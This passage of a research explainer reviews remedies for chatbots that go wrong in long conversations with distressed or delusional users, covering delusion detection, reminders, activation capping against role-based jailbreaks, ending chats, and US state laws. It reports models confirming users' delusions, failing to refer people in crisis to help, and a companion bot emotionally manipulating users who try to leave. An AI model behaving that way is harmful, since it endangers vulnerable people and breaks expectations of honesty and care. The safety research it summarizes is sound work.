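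False alarms would be very common in real use. On test posts, the program caught 88% of the delusion-related ones and wrongly flagged about 2% to 6% of the rest, depending on which reported accuracy figure is used. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in every million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, the program would catch 88 of those 100 and wrongly flag at least 20,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. This may be acceptable if a flag only makes the next reply a little more cautious. The researchers did not try the remedy on the comparison users, so its effect on ordinary conversations is unknown.

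### Distress with and without delusions

The comparison users in that experiment differed from the others in many ways. *Lost in Delusion* matched its users more closely by simulating each of 30 invented people twice, with the same pattern of distress but a delusion in only one version. Over 16 turns, each simulated user went from casual conversation to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others.

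Without any remedy, the six models differed widely in how often they confirmed the user's delusion. In the delusional version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. During the last four turns, when the danger was greatest, the small model OLMo-3-7B directed distressed users to help in 37.2% of its replies if they had no delusion and 8.3% if they did.

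The models detected the person's distress but were less likely to act on it. When the researchers asked them to assess it, they rated it at the highest available level in at least 88% of the most dangerous turns, with or without a delusion.

The researchers then tested several remedies on the four open models. They left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because early checks found little left to improve. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the remedy made referrals to help more likely.

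| What the researchers added | Odds ratio for referring the user to help | Less confirmation of delusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Model assesses distress before replying | 1.88 | No |
| Model assesses delusion, then writes guidance for its reply | 1.91 | Yes |
| Model writes guidance without an assessment | 0.81 (not significant) | No |
| Fixed safety instructions | 1.71 | Not significantly |
| Model summarizes the conversation before replying | 0.61 | No, possibly more |

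When the user had no delusion, assessing distress reduced the odds that a model would enable harm to 0.36 times their original level. For delusional users, the combined estimate is about 0.97 times the original odds (0.36 × 2.69), which is almost no change. The only remedy that clearly reduced the confirmation of delusions was assessing the delusion and then writing guidance, but referrals remained below the level for users without delusions.

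Summarizing the conversation made matters worse, perhaps because the model restated the delusion before replying. OpenAI's safety summaries are much narrower and record signs of danger rather than the whole conversation. But chatbots that compress long chats into general summaries may have the same problem, because a summary can preserve the user's false belief along with the facts.

The best remedy also requires the model to recognize delusions, and some of the models that most needed it did this poorly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without delusions. Such false alarms could lead a chatbot to treat a grieving or frightened person as mentally ill. Even a model that recognizes delusions accurately can respond safely but unhelpfully. In delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than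 GPT-5.5, although human graders agreed only weakly about what counted as dismissive.

These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled. The simulated users reacted to each reply, so the results combine a remedy's effect on the chatbot's replies with its effect on what the users said next.

### Repeating the instructions

If instructions lose influence as a conversation grows, a developer can repeat them, as Anthropic does with the reminders it attaches to users' messages. Liu and colleagues tested repetition in a pilot study in which nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations with a model. In one conversation, the model received periodic grounding, which is a series of repeated prompts intended to stop it from building on unsupported beliefs. In another it received a single safety instruction, and in the third, neither.

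On a scale from −1 to 4, where higher scores mean more endorsement of the user's unsupported beliefs, periodic grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention. The difference is statistically significant despite the small sample. But periodic grounding scored only 0.03 points lower than the single instruction, which could easily be chance. Repetition may not help much in a 12-turn conversation because a single instruction has had little time to lose its effect, so the result could be different over 300 messages.

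The content of a reminder may matter more than its timing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders in simulated conversations, sending them either on a fixed schedule or only when the chatbot had drifted too far from its assigned character. Repeating the full description of the character, or asking the chatbot to reflect on it, slowed the drift by 22% to 38%. An instruction about the specific behavior that had slipped slowed it by 87%. This suggests that telling a chatbot it has stopped questioning a user's theory would work better than repeating its general safety rules. But the study measured how consistently the chatbot kept to its character, which would not make it safe if the character itself were dangerous.

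Reminders can also appear to work for reasons unrelated to their content. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a short reminder of the model's identity and an example of the correct format in long coding sessions. The combination improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four formatting tasks unlike the example, but a placebo message with the same structure and no reminder of identity worked just as well. Neither Liu and colleagues' pilot nor the delusion-score experiment compared its remedy with such a placebo.

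### Activation capping

Other remedies leave the conversation unchanged and alter the model's internal activity. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to limit persona drift. At each chosen layer, the method applies this formula to every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the lowest allowed position on that axis. The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise it to τ; otherwise the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

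In the earlier two-number example, the axis was (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (5, 2) had a position of 4.6. If τ is 8, the position is 3.4 too low, so the formula adds 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activations. The new activations are about (7.0, 4.7), and their position is 8.

Lu and colleagues set the cap's threshold, τ, at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of sample replies, close to the assistant's usual position. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get around safeguards. Without the cap, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models, so a reduction of that size would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

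The models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. However, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and caps and chose the one that best balanced safety and ability on these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new tests.

In replays of troubled conversations, the cap also changed how the models treated vulnerable users. Qwen originally encouraged a user who was withdrawing from other people to rely on it alone, but with the cap it stayed supportive and suggested connecting with others. These are individual examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the cap prevents unsafe replies to people in distress.

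Activation capping might also make a model worse at legitimate role-play, such as writing a villain's dialogue, and none of the four ability tests measures this directly. Only someone who can modify the running model can use the method, and Lu and colleagues say that using it in a commercial product is still an open challenge.

### Do reminders change what people do?

ChatGPT's break reminder appears during very long sessions, but it is unclear whether it leads people to stop. The closest experiments tested notices shown before a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed policy with a chatbot after seeing no label, a label identifying it as AI, or a disclosure that it intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*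 (2026) found that a general warning also helped people resist persuasion.

A notice can therefore change how people respond to a chatbot, at least when it gives them useful information. A notice that only states that the chatbot is an AI may not, because 98% of the people who saw no label already knew. It is also unlikely to help someone who believes the AI is sentient, since that person already accepts that it is an AI. Both experiments placed the notice before a chat about a political or policy topic, so they didn't test reminders that interrupt a lonely or frightened person after three hours.

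The chatbot itself may also discourage people from leaving, which could make reminders to take a break less effective. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which a companion chatbot responded to a user's goodbye in different ways. In one condition it asked why the user was leaving already, and in another it role-played grabbing the user's arm.

### Ending the conversation

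Ending a conversation prevents further unsafe replies in it, whatever caused them. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT can automatically end conversations that show a fixation on violence, according to *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company also reported more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026. The feature departs from OpenAI's 2024 guidelines on mental health conversations, which told the model not to quit.

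The benefit may be brief, since a user can usually start another chat, which may contain no warning about the old one. Safety summaries could supply that warning. The user may also have nobody else to talk to at that moment, which is especially concerning in conversations about suicide.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for users under 18 is the strictest remedy. It removes the risk of long conversations for every minor the company correctly identifies, but it also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who relied on it. Before the ban, a two-hour daily limit gave them about four weeks to adjust.

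The evidence on withdrawal is mixed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely, but they mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and had agreed to stop. People may react differently if they lose a companion without choosing to. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), one user of the companion app Replika described its effect on their mental health as "pretty immediate and pretty powerful". About a third of users in that study reported negative consequences, such as shame about the relationship. Neither study shows whether the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI were better or worse off.

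### What the laws require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to point users who express suicidal thoughts toward help. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are already in force. New York's law has no special duties for minors, though the state has since passed a separate law for them.

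California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires periodic reminders to minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The interval for the law's disclosures is three hours, according to AI Law Wiki. The invented user who chatted through one night sent 80 messages an hour. At that pace, the first reminder would appear after about 240 messages. In the replay test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's risk score nearly doubled within the first 50 messages.

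California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. By default, chatbots must limit minors to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). Parents can change these limits. The law also requires independent safety audits and measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to depend on them emotionally. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the law.

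Adam's parents say he was using ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, so a two-hour limit would have cut his use almost in half if he had kept to it. But one hour is long enough for about 80 messages, and time limits would not affect a teenager who chats for ten minutes a day for months. Parental alerts could help in both cases if the chatbot detects the danger.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with protections that include alerting parents when a child is in trouble. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested it and found that the guardrails did not work as advertised and that it behaved much like the previous version, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026).

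In October 2026, New York took a different approach with a law that restricts what chatbots can say to minors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers 12 features, including flattery or sycophancy, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). Restricting flattery targets a likely cause of delusional spirals more directly than a time limit does, although the line between flattery and ordinary encouragement is unclear. The law also restricts the use of something a child confided earlier, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Without an exception for safety, that rule could conflict with safety summaries, which depend on remembering such disclosures.

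Protecting minors also burdens adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections for minors. New York's law may also lead to age checks for adults who want the restricted features. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification and blanket bans have proved ineffective for social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

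Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, comes closest to addressing a decline within a conversation. Tobey and colleagues explain that it requires "additional intervention" when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, and that companies must use clinical expertise to decide what that intervention involves. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to have procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. These duties depend on what the user has disclosed and how the chatbot has already responded, so they can apply at any point in a conversation.
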